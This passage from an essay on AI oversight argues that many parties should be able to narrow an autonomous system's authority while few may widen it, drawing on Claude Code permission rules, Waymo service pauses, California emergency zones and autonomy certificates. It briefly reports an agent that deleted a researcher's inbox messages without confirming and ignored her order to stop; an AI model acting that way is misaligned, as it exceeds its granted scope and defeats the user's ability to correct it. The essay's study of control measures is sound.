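Many users give a system more authority than they seem to intend, even though they know best what they want from it. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let at least some shell commands run without their approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. Anthropic's automatic mode suspends the broadest rules while it is on, so the company in effect lets users relax some limits but not others.

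The operator has records from every user or vehicle and can act within hours. Waymo paused its freeway service in May at a cost to itself, which shows that a company will sometimes suspend a service without an order. But an operator loses money every week a service stays closed, so it may reopen too soon. A regulator doesn't have that incentive, but it usually learns of problems later and has authority only within its own territory, so Waymo itself extended the November pause to other states.

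People at the scene may be the first to know about a danger, but during the San Francisco power cut city officials had to go through Waymo. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that now let local emergency officials declare a temporary zone that driverless cars may not enter. Cars already inside must leave, and a company whose cars break the rule may have its permit restricted or suspended. Officials can act on a specific danger, such as a street on fire, without having to judge how good the cars are in general.

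Software can react fastest, but the supervised agent shouldn't enforce its own limits. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text for the agent to interpret. A counter in a separate program, like the one in Claude Code, works even if the agent misunderstands the user.

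These arguments support letting many people narrow a system's authority but only a few widen it. An unnecessary restriction causes delay, but the operator can lift it the next day, whereas an unjustified extension may cause irreversible harm. Whoever widens a system's authority should have evidence from audits and answer for the results. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" describing how an agent behaves, which would give users some of that evidence. A certificate would need an expiry date because the agent may change after the body tests it.

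In its January 2026 constitution for the Claude models, Anthropic expects to let AI systems do more by themselves as its trust in them grows, but urges extreme caution about giving them power that people couldn't take back. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should work on each task within a scope agreed with its user, including which side effects are acceptable. That scope should end at a stated time or condition unless the user renews it.

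Both approaches are compatible with granting authority by task, since one treats irreversible power separately and the other makes authority expire. Neither specifies how much evidence is needed to extend that authority. A long run of approvals isn't enough, because a reviewer who approves everything gives every system a clean record. Anthropic's comparison of its automated check with human testers is a good reason to replace a weak check with a stronger one, but it doesn't show that the agent's own error rate is low enough for every task. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.
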